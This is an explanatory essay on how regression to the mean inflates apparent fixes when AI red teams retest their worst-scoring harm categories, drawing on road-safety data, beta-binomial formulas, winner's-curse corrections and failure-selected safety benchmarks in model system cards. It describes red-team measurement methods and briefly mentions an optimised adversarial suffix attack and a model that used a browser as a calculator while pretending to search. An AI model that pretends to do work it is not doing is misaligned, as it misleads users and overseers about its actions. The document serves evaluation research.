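# Regression to the mean when AI red-teaming targets the worst-performing categories

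## Why the worst-scoring categories tend to improve on their own

Red-teaming means testing an AI system with inputs meant to make it misbehave, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Red teams often sort these inputs into categories, find the ones where the system failed most, try to fix the failures, and test again. The chosen categories tend to improve on the second test, but part of that improvement would have appeared even if nobody had fixed anything. That part comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of a group picked for an extreme score to score closer to the average when measured again. Road-safety researchers met the same problem decades earlier, because highway agencies also pick their worst sites, repair them, and count the crashes again.

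### What a red-team test produces

A tester sends the model an input, usually a written prompt, and a judge decides whether the model's response is a failure. The judge may be a human reader, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model with scoring instructions. The failure rate is the share of inputs on which the judge recorded a failure. Red-team papers call this the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use it to argue that a mitigation made a system safer.

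A category is a group of inputs that the team scores together, such as a harm topic (self-harm), an attack style (role-play) or a type of task. Most teams take their categories from somebody else. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks, 4 proposed a new one and 19 had none. Categories can be very small. One evaluation that Chouldechova and colleagues examine had ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, so a single extra failure moved a category's rate by ten percentage points.

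According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), AI laboratories usually assemble a set of adversarial prompts, score the responses, compare the results with those of earlier versions or with fixed thresholds, and publish them. A team that cannot work on everything also ranks the categories by failure rate and works on the worst few, perhaps by training the model on more examples of good refusals or by adding a filter. When the next test shows lower failure rates in those categories, it is natural to conclude that the fix worked.

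### Regression to the mean

Each category has a true failure rate, the rate it would show under unlimited testing by the same method. A real test is finite, so the observed rate is the true rate plus some luck, good or bad. Categories can rank among the worst because they have high true rates or because they had bad luck, and most of those at the very top have some of both. When the team retests these categories, their new luck is on average neither good nor bad, so the group's observed failure rate tends to fall even if no true rate has changed.

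Suppose that twenty categories all have a true failure rate of 10%, and that the team tries fifty inputs in each. A typical category will show five failures, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one will show nine or more. The "worst" category would then have a measured failure rate of at least 18%. If the team tries fifty new inputs in that category, it should see about five failures. Real categories do differ in their true rates, so the effect is usually smaller than in this example.

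The name "regression to the mean" goes back to Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). Galton found that the heights of adult children deviated from the average by only about two-thirds as much as their parents' heights did.

Road-safety researchers Ezra Hauer and Bhagwant Persaud published some of the clearest data on this effect in 1983. They compared accidents in two successive years on 20,762 one-kilometre sections of highway in Ontario. The 142 sections with seven or more accidents in the first year had 1,264 in total that year and 907 the next, a fall of 28%. Across the whole network, accidents per section rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.746. No treatment programme explains the fall on the worst sections, and although some might have had repairs or stricter policing, Hauer and Persaud thought this could account for little of it. They pointed out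 that a treatment with no effect, applied to the worst sections, would have seemed about 30% effective.

At the other end of the table, the 12,859 sections with no accidents in the first year had 5,199 in the second. These sections had never been perfectly safe, and their clean year was partly good luck. The ranking still identified dangerous roads, because the 142 worst sections averaged more than six accidents each in the second year, over eight times the network average. They were just less dangerous than their worst year suggested.

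Repairs are easier to rule out in another of Hauer and Persaud's data sets, which covers about 2,600 rural junctions in Sweden that nobody had physically altered. Junctions with four reported accidents in the first period had 43% fewer in the second, after adjustment for traffic and the length of the periods. *Illustrating Regression to the Mean*, an appendix to a National Academies report, shows the same pattern in later counts of collisions between vehicles and wildlife on 3,699 one-mile road segments in Utah. The overall average hardly changed between two three-year periods. But when the segments are grouped by their first count, every group that started with at least one crash had fewer in the second period, while the segments that started with none had 431.

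A longer record reduces regression to the mean but doesn't eliminate it. Hauer and Persaud had seven years of accident data for 828 kilometres of rural road in Israel, and used the last year as the "after" period. Accidents fell by 55% on sections picked for having three or more in the year before, and by 21% on sections picked for averaging three or more a year over the previous six years. The 21% figure is rough because it rests on only seven sections. In the larger group of sections averaging at least one accident a year, the fall shrank more smoothly as the record lengthened, from 40% with one year to 14% with six.

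### Where chance enters a red-team score

Whether two cars crash at a junction depends partly on luck, because they have to arrive at the same moment. Luck also affects a red-team score, in four places.

One source of chance variation in a category's score is which prompts are sampled. Fifty prompts about phishing are a sample of all possible phishing requests, and another fifty might have been easier or harder for the model to refuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The standard deviation from sampling the questions alone is about five correct answers, so the two-answer difference is no evidence that the second model is better, even if each model always answers a given question the same way.

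A language model often responds differently to the same request because it normally picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models under twenty combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random process). Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The instability varied by category. On one model, responses were unstable for 89% of the requests for copyrighted text and none of the self-harm requests. The score for a category that a model only sometimes refuses can therefore change much more from test to test than the score for one it firmly refuses.

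*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows this effect in prompts that look safe. The study collected five responses from a small model to each of 5,694 safety prompts, then 150 responses to each in a separate run. The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the short run failed at least once in the long one. These prompts are like the Ontario sections with a clean first year. The comparison is uneven because a rare failure has far more chances to appear in 150 attempts than in five, but it shows that a score of zero on a few attempts is often partly luck.

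Judges also make mistakes, but only mistakes that vary from one test to the next contribute to regression. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 520 responses from one model and got failure rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from one human annotator's labels. Some of these errors would repeat. One judge wrongly flagged 34 responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. That judge would make a weapons category look just as bad in the second test as in the first. Under the definition used here, such a repeated error is part of the true failure rate, even if it is misleading. Larsen also found errors that vary. At least nine of 81 verdict changes for one model at temperature zero came from the judge alone.

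A team may also replace its judge between tests. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that, when models graded search results under one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 wrongly assessed 6.7% of the results that Llama 3 had assessed correctly.

The last source is the model version itself, because two versions can differ in ways that nobody intended. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, observed that models given the same extra training with different random seeds could behave differently on the same tests. ("Regression" in their title is the software term for something that used to work and now does not.) Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of several open models. Each newer release was better on average but failed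 some items that the older one had got right. On one set of programming problems, the newer model in each update failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the older one had solved. The older model's low confidence explained only some of these losses.

If an update can break items for no evident reason, it can presumably repair others in the same way, and a category that was high on the list of worst performers because of one version's quirks will then drop. This is an inference, since Sheng and Lu tested knowledge, mathematics and programming, not safety, and they counted losses, whereas regression in a red-team score depends on accidental gains. Separating a version's quirks from the luck of a single response also takes care. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, runs each item several times and checks whether the change between versions exceeds the variation within one.

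### When a second test shows the effect and when it does not

Whether a category regresses depends on how much of this luck changes in the second test. If the team sends the same inputs to the same model at temperature zero and uses the same judge, the responses and verdicts should be identical, and the worst category should score exactly as badly as before. *FAER* (2026) reports such a case, in which a small model gave byte-for-byte identical output on each of 64 mathematics problems in runs with three different seeds. But repetition is not always this exact. In Larsen's tests, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and to noise in the judge.

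A stable score of this kind still depends partly on which inputs happened to be drawn, so a team could mistake it for an accurate one. Rerunning the same inputs cannot remove that luck, but new inputs will, and even a small rewording can be enough. On the same 64 problems, *FAER* found that adding a short note about answer format to the end of the prompt changed a quarter of the answers without any clear change in overall accuracy.

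Regression returns when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same, because the old version's quirks disappear. Red teams normally test a new model after a fix. Using a fixed seed or lowering the temperature doesn't prevent this regression because, as Wang writes, this "only works on the exact same model". More inputs per category reduce the effect of chance in which inputs are selected, much as more years of accident data reduced the effect of chance in Israel. But even with thousands of inputs, part of a category's score can still come from the quirks of one version.

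### Roads and test categories

The terms used in road safety apply fairly directly to red-teaming. *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* (1994), a Federal Highway Administration study of new traffic signals at 13 Minnesota intersections, notes that agencies generally choose sites for treatment because of their high accident counts. It warns that a simple before-and-after comparison of sites chosen this way will probably overstate the benefit.

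| Road safety | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Site (a road section or a junction) | Category |
| Crash | Failure |
| Exposure: volume of traffic | Exposure: number of test attempts |
| Blackspot, a site singled out for its many crashes | Category singled out for its high failure rate |
| Treatment, such as a new traffic signal | Fix, such as further training or a filter |

The comparison with roads is also weaker because attackers, unlike most drivers, look for weak points. In what Chouldechova and colleagues call direct attacks, the tester builds the input against the system under test. One well-known method adjusts a string of characters over 500 steps until it gets through. Such inputs are selected because the model fails on them, and they may fit that model so closely that they work much less well against any new one. If the team reuses them after an update, the harm rate could fall by more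 than anything seen on the Ontario highways. If it builds new attacks against the new model, the rate may not fall at all. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the combination of model, attack method, scoring rule and sampling. The percentages from roads are therefore evidence that the effect exists and can be large, but they don't predict its size in a red-team test.

Further training can also change a model's responses in every category, including those it was not meant to affect, whereas a traffic signal is installed at a single junction.

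Finally, harm categories have no physical boundaries. Road analysts also choose where to draw lines. The Minnesota study counted every accident within 250 feet of an intersection, and Hauer and Persaud divided Ontario's highways into one-kilometre sections. But the road determines which sections are next to each other, whereas no physical layout separates fraud from phishing. Larsen's requests had no category labels, so Larsen later sorted them into twelve harm categories by searching for keywords. Of the 876 requests, 292 matched no keywords and went under "other". A different keyword list could have produced a different worst category from the same responses.

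## Calculating the improvement to expect when nothing was fixed

How far a bad category's measured failure rate should fall on a retest without a fix depends on how many inputs the team tried in it and how much true failure rates differ between categories. The more the true rates differ, the less of a high measured rate is due to luck, and the less it should fall. In practice, a team has to estimate the spread of true rates from its own results, using empirical Bayes methods, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the spread is already known.

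### The expected retest score of one category

The beta distribution is a standard way to describe how rates between 0 and 1 vary. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). For a given mean, the rates vary less when a + b is larger. If the categories' true failure rates follow a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 18, written Beta(2,18), they average 10%, and about 95% of them are between 1% and 26%.

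Before any testing, the probability density of a true rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). If a tester tries n independent inputs, the chance of x failures is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives p^(a+x−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−x−1). This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x, so its mean is

expected true rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n).

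This is also the failure rate to expect on a retest with new inputs if nothing about the model has changed. The formula treats the category as if the team had already run a + b tests on it and seen a failures. It can also be written as

expected true rate = overall mean + [n / (n + a + b)] × (observed rate − overall mean).

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the category's gap from the mean that persists. The table applies the formula to a category with an observed failure rate of 30% when true rates follow Beta(2,18).

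| Inputs tried | Failures | Share of the gap that persists | Expected retest | Apparent reduction with no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 33% | 16.7% | 44% |
| 50 | 15 | 71% | 24.3% | 19% |
| 200 | 60 | 91% | 28.2% | 6% |

With ten inputs, a useless fix would seem to cut failures by almost half. These figures are averages over many retests. In the 50-input case, the failure rate in a retest with 50 new inputs has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, and roughly a quarter of such retests would show no fall.

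The formula raises low scores in the same way. A category with no failures in 50 inputs has an expected true rate of 2.9%.

The formula uses only the category's own counts, so it gives the same answer whether the team chose the category at random or because it was the worst on the list. If the assumed distribution of true rates is right, the team needs no further correction for having picked an extreme case.

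### Picking the worst of many

At one extreme, every category has the same true rate and none of the gap persists, as in the earlier example of twenty categories at 10% with 50 inputs each. The chance that all twenty show at most k failures is the chance that one does, raised to the twentieth power. Calculating this for every k gives an average of 9.3 failures for the worst category, which is an observed rate of 18.5%, and the 8.5 points above the true rate are entirely due to chance.

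The excess grows with the number of categories, but more and more slowly:

| Categories, each with 50 inputs and a true rate of 10% | Average observed rate of the worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 16.9% |
| 20 | 18.5% |
| 50 | 20.5% |
| 100 | 21.9% |

The number of inputs per category matters more. With 200 inputs in each of the twenty categories, the worst category would score about 14%, and with ten it would score about 30%. Dividing 1,000 inputs into a hundred categories of ten, instead of twenty of fifty, raises the worst category's expected score from 18.5% to 39% with no change in the model.

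Most red teams are somewhere between this extreme and a list on which every difference is real. If the true rates of twenty categories follow Beta(2,18) and each category gets 50 inputs, the worst observed rate is 28% on average, and that category should score about 23% on a retest. About 13 of the 18 percentage points between the worst observed rate and the 10% mean are real, and the other 5 are luck.

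### Measuring how much of the gap persists

A team can measure the persisting share directly by testing all its categories twice, with new inputs the second time and no fix in between. The chance errors in two independent rounds have nothing in common, so the covariance between the rounds equals the variance of the true rates. The variance within one round is the variance of the true rates plus that of the errors. If both rounds use the same number of inputs per category, then

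correlation between rounds = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of errors).

For Beta(2,18) and 50 inputs, this is 0.0043/(0.0043 + 0.0017), or 0.71, which matches n/(n + a + b) in the first table. If the rounds differ in size, the team should use the slope of a line that predicts the second score from the first.

A team can estimate reliability from one round by splitting each category's inputs at random into two halves and correlating the halves' scores across categories. This correlation, r, is the reliability of a test half as long, and the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts it to the reliability of the full test. In the example, halves of 25 inputs should correlate at 0.56, which converts to 0.71.

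Such estimates are rough when there are few categories. With twenty categories and a measured correlation of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the expected retest result for a category at 30% could be anywhere from 18% to 28%.

Using a single persisting share for the whole list is also an approximation, because a straight line that fits the middle of the list may not fit both ends. On the Ontario highways, about 69% of the gap from the network average persisted for the worst sections, but only about 48% for the sections with a clean first year.

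Many teams work on every category above some cut-off instead of the single worst. Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, give a formula for this case, which assumes that true rates and errors both follow normal distributions:

expected fall = [s_w² / √(s_w² + s_b²)] × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − μ) / √(s_w² + s_b²).

Here c is the cut-off, μ is the overall mean, s_b is the standard deviation of the true rates and s_w is that of the chance errors. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. In the running example, s_b is 6.5 points and s_w is 4.1. For a cut-off of 20%, the formula gives an expected fall of 3.9 points. The exact beta-binomial calculation gives 4.3 points, from 25.1% to 20.8%. The normal formula is slightly low because failure rates near 10% have a long tail on the high side.

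### Repeated and near-duplicate inputs

All these calculations assume n independent inputs. Red-team data often contain many more verdicts than independent inputs, because testers sample several responses to one prompt or write many versions of one request.

Suppose that a category has m prompts and that the tester samples k responses to each, so there are mk verdicts. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt. It is 1 if every response to a given prompt gets the same verdict, and 0 if all the prompts are equally likely to produce a failure. The variance of the category's score is then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what mk separate prompts would give. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

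effective n = mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Ten prompts with five responses each make 50 verdicts. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 10, and a category at 30% should score 16.7% on new prompts, rather than the 24.3% expected if all 50 verdicts were independent. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 17 and the expected retest score is 19.1%. Collecting more responses per prompt cannot raise the effective sample size above m/ρ, where m is the number of prompts. With ten prompts and ρ at 0.5, that limit is 20.

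An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how ρ depends on the sampling temperature. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under dozens of settings of two Llama 2 chat models. For the larger model, the average chance of failure stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts changed. When a model always picks the most probable next word, each prompt should fail either every time or never, so ρ is 1 and 4,900 verdicts provide no more information about the category than 100 do. (Small hardware effects caused occasional exceptions.) At higher temperatures, many prompts failed less often, while others that had practically never failed began to fail occasionally. Chouldechova and colleagues did not calculate ρ, but if the average stays the same, ρ must fall as the individual chances move away from 0 and 1. Repeated responses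 therefore add more information at higher temperatures, though still less than the same number of new prompts would.

Some teams count a prompt as a failure if any of its responses fails. Each prompt then yields one result, so n is the number of prompts. The resulting rate is not comparable to a single-response failure rate.

Near-duplicate prompts have the same effect as repeated responses, with ρ now the correlation between verdicts on different versions of a request. For light rewording, ρ is probably well above zero, since such rewording left three-quarters of the answers unchanged in the *FAER* tests. Duplication adds the most noise when it is uneven. If 25 of a category's 50 prompts are versions of one request and always get the same verdict, the category's plain failure rate is as noisy as a rate from about four independent prompts. Counting that request once would raise the effective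 number of prompts to 26.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

This effect is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens without rival bidders: someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

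Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each estimated with a standard error of one. If the true values are equal, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 0.85 on average. The excess is 0.54 if neighbouring true values are one unit apart and 0.21 if they are two units apart. These last two figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which made the excess seem to shrink much faster as the true values moved apart.

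A red team picks the worst option instead of the best, so the retest tends to look better than expected, and it is easy to credit the fix. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The same distinction applies to red teams. If every category got the same number of independent inputs, the one with the highest observed failure rate also has the highest expected true rate, so it is still the best guess at where the model is weakest. But the team would be wrong to measure progress from that observed rate.

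Several papers from 2026 examine when it is worth correcting for the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies public leaderboards that rank language models by benchmark score. To estimate how much the top score is inflated, its correction draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, and ranks all the models again on that sample. It then subtracts the new top model's score on the full set from its score on the sample. The average difference over thousands of draws, scaled down to allow for the smaller sample, is the estimated inflation.

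On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the method lowered the leaders' 79.2% score by 0.9 points. On two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, closer in size to a red-team category, it lowered the top score by 3.1 and 3.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

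The method can also correct too much. In a simulation with two models whose true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high, and the correction removed most of that. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the method still subtracted about 0.2 points, though there was almost no inflation to remove. Xu and colleagues also find that for closely matched models, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. In the worst-of-twenty example, going from 50 to 200 inputs per category likewise cuts the excess from 8.5 points to about 4.

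Their figures cover only chance variation in which tasks are in the benchmark, because the method reuses one fixed set of responses and verdicts. A red team using this method would miss the variation in responses and judges. It would also have to resample inputs within each category, because its categories do not share the same tasks.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections in simulated experiments, mostly between two options, and found that none was best in every case. When the options were equally good, the least biased estimate of the winner's value came from cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one half of the data, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected score did best, because luck seldom decided the winner and a correction mostly added noise. When the gap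 was moderate, the best method depended on whether the aim was low bias, low average squared error or a reliable confidence interval. The methods ranked almost the same on bias and squared error when the outcomes were pass-or-fail, the kind red teams record.

The simulation closest to red-teaming used up to ten options, with a mixture of zero and small differences modelled on a commercial website-testing platform. Shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average as the beta formula does, gave the lowest squared error. None of the corrections increased the chance of choosing the right option. Sample splitting and cross-fitting made the choice worse, because they select on only half the data at a time.

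Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can move an estimate too far toward the mean when an option really is far from the rest. In the running example, a category with 30 failures in 50 inputs would have an expected true rate of 46%. But if true rates followed Beta(2,18), a given category would show 30 or more failures only about once in 40,000 tests. Such a result suggests that the assumed distribution is wrong for that category, perhaps because the model has no working safeguard there. The statistical model in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives each experiment its own shrinkage parameter alongside a common one, so an outlier can keep more of its distance from the mean.

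Selection can inflate the measured improvement a second time when a team tries several candidate fixes on the same inputs and reports the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent problem in searching for the best prompt on a benchmark. Their method freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. One part is used to set each candidate's weight, and the other supplies the scores. In their experiments, reporting the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and it sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned version was worth deploying.

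New data removes the luck of selection only if the scores are unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work, set up so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method, which predicts outcomes with a statistical model, still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also shows mathematically that splitting the data need not prevent such false gains, because the optimizer picks options for which the model's predictions are too favourable. Plain averages of observed outcomes do not have this problem. A red team that runs new inputs and counts the failures therefore gets a more reliable estimate than one that uses a model to predict how a category would score after a fix.

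## Finding out whether a test set was selected on failures

The calculations so far assume that the team chose its inputs without looking at how any model had responded to them. Many published test sets contain only inputs chosen because a model failed on them. Luck then affects the choice of individual inputs as well as the choice of categories. Suppose that a model fails 30% of the time on each prompt of a certain kind, and that a team tries each prompt once and keeps only those on which the model failed. The model's failure rate on the kept prompts is 100% on the first try and about 30% on a second.

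To judge a reported improvement, an auditor needs to know who chose the test inputs, which model's failures they based the choice on, and whether that model is also the baseline. If it is, some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, makes it easy to find out which model's failures were used to select the prompts for one test. The test looks for harmful stereotypes by comparing responses to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose its 600 or so prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias on them. The card compares GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Thinking but not with GPT-4o-mini, so none of the three models was scored on prompts chosen because it had happened to do badly on them.

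### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

The same facts are harder to find for the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's tests of whether its models produce disallowed content. OpenAI introduced them in its system card for ChatGPT agent because recent models had scored almost perfectly on its older standard tests.

OpenAI has described the selection in almost the same words in its system cards from October 2025 through the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. It built the tests "around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and it warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) state more directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, that the tests consist of real user prompts "that previously induced model misbehavior". An auditor who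 searches only for the word "representative" could be misled, because the cards also call these conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data".

OpenAI chose the inputs based on failures, but the cards do not name the "existing models" or give the number of failures required for a conversation to be included.

### The October 2025 update on sensitive conversations

The selection matters most in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress. It added two test sets to the Production Benchmarks. One covers mental health, mainly signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The addendum reports the share of responses that were not unsafe,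 which the table below converts to failure rates.

| Category | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| Harassment, threatening | 34.7% | 29.4% |
| Illicit, non-violent | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Hate, threatening | 22.0% | 20.9% |
| Illicit, violent | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| Sexual, exploitative | 21.5% | 9.0% |
| Hate, non-violent | 20.0% | 14.7% |
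| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Sexual, minors | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% |

The failure rate fell by 65 percentage points on the mental health set and 47 on the emotional reliance set. On the eleven older sets, it fell by about five points on average, from 19.0% to 13.6%.

Selection on failure would produce this pattern. The two new sets did not exist when the August model came out, and that model was ChatGPT's default until October, so OpenAI probably chose the conversations in them partly based on that model's failures. The older sets were already available when the model launched. But a successful fix would produce the same pattern, because mental health and emotional reliance were two of the three areas OpenAI was trying to improve. The third was self-harm, where the failure rates on the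 two older sets fell by a little under half.

The August model's scores suggest that some of the luck had already been removed. OpenAI ran that model on the new sets retrospectively, and it failed 73% of the time on one and 49% on the other. Both rates would have been 100% if OpenAI had picked every conversation because the August model responded unsafely, and had then scored those same responses. So the model was scored on new responses, or other models supplied some of the failures, or some of the original responses were less than ideal without being unsafe. Scoring new responses removes the luck of a single draw, but not the effect of quirks specific to one model version.

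OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the new model reduced undesired responses in production traffic by an estimated 65% to 80%. This is the best-known figure from the update, and it does not come from the selected conversations. The announcement also gives results for more than 1,000 selected conversations in each of the three areas, along with ratings by clinicians.

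| Area | Failure rate on selected conversations, August to October | Reduction on selected conversations | Estimated reduction in production traffic | Reduction rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

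In two of the three areas, the reduction is larger on the selected conversations than in production. Regression to the mean could explain some of that gap, but so could other differences. The production estimate for self-harm includes the effect of additional safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI also has to find the relevant conversations automatically. It estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so small changes in the method can change the result. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on conversations that were also chosen to be challenging, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

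The production estimates are good evidence that the October model was better. The published facts are not enough to determine how much of the improvement on the selected conversations is regression to the mean. It could account for a small or substantial part of the 65-point fall on the mental health set.

### Running the old model again

A team could measure part of the effect by rerunning the unchanged old model on the conversations where it had failed. OpenAI does not report this comparison for the Production Benchmarks, but each card includes new scores for older models, which provide some useful evidence.

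Failure rates often rise with a new release, but they would almost always fall if the newer model in each comparison had a large built-in advantage. Williams and colleagues list the scores for nine categories over three successive updates, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. The newer model did worse in 14 of the 27 comparisons, did better in 10 and tied in three. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.4 Thinking in six of nine categories, although OpenAI considers most of these differences too small to be significant and blames one on wrongly graded translation requests. The advantage therefore seems small in comparisons between later releases, or at least smaller than the real differences between the models.

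The older models' scores also change from card to card. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on 0.9% of the conversations about sexual content involving minors in the March 2026 card and on 5.2% in the April card, while GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 3.4% in both. The newer model therefore looked worse than its predecessor in March and better in April, and the same reversal happened in the hate category. OpenAI explains that it scores the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat. A team that tests only the new model and copies the old one's score from an earlier document may get the direction of the change wrong.

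OpenAI has also developed a test, called deployment simulation, that does not select on failure. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response, which an automated grader checks for failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies this test to both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5, with conversations from the same source. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these changes could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories.

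Statisticians might call the simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations a resample baseline, because the model stays the same and only the responses are new. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2 in the median category, which OpenAI considers mostly consistent with noise. This comparison measures how faithfully the test reproduces real use. It does not measure regression on the Production Benchmarks, because nobody had picked the conversations for their failures. Differences between the test and real use can matter more than luck. In the earlier study by Williams and colleagues, the forecast for one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. A team that compares a new model's simulated rate with an old model's real rate may mistake such an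 error for a fix. OpenAI avoided this in July by comparing one simulation with another.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of selected and unselected inputs. It reports factual errors on two sets of conversations, one that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors and one that represents ordinary fact-heavy use. On both sets, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made roughly 30% fewer. Selection on failure therefore added little to the measured improvement in this case. The result may not carry over to the October 2025 update, because OpenAI does not say how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5 Instant, the baseline.

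### Benchmarks that keep what models get wrong

Benchmark designers select on failure to keep their tests from becoming too easy. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the organisers tried each submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. Some of the questions are multiple-choice. A model that guesses at random among five options should get four-fifths of such questions wrong, and only those stay in the test. When the same model takes the finished test, its score on these questions should rise from zero to 20% by chance, even though the model hasn't improved.

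A stricter definition of failure reduces this effect. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that eight models all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs, or 24 failed attempts per item. If every attempt had a 20% chance of success, models would fail an item three times in a row about half the time, but 24 times in a row only about once in 200. Items that models fail this consistently are nearly always either hard for these models or flawed, for example because the answer key is wrong.

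*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November 2026, contains 544 prompts selected to be easy for people. They come in families of four, each developed from a seed prompt that some model had got wrong and that passed a filter for being simple, relatable and surprising to fail. The five best models nevertheless answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Failures on easy questions may often be intermittent, or may come from weaker models, so a single failure is a poor guide to how often the best models will fail.

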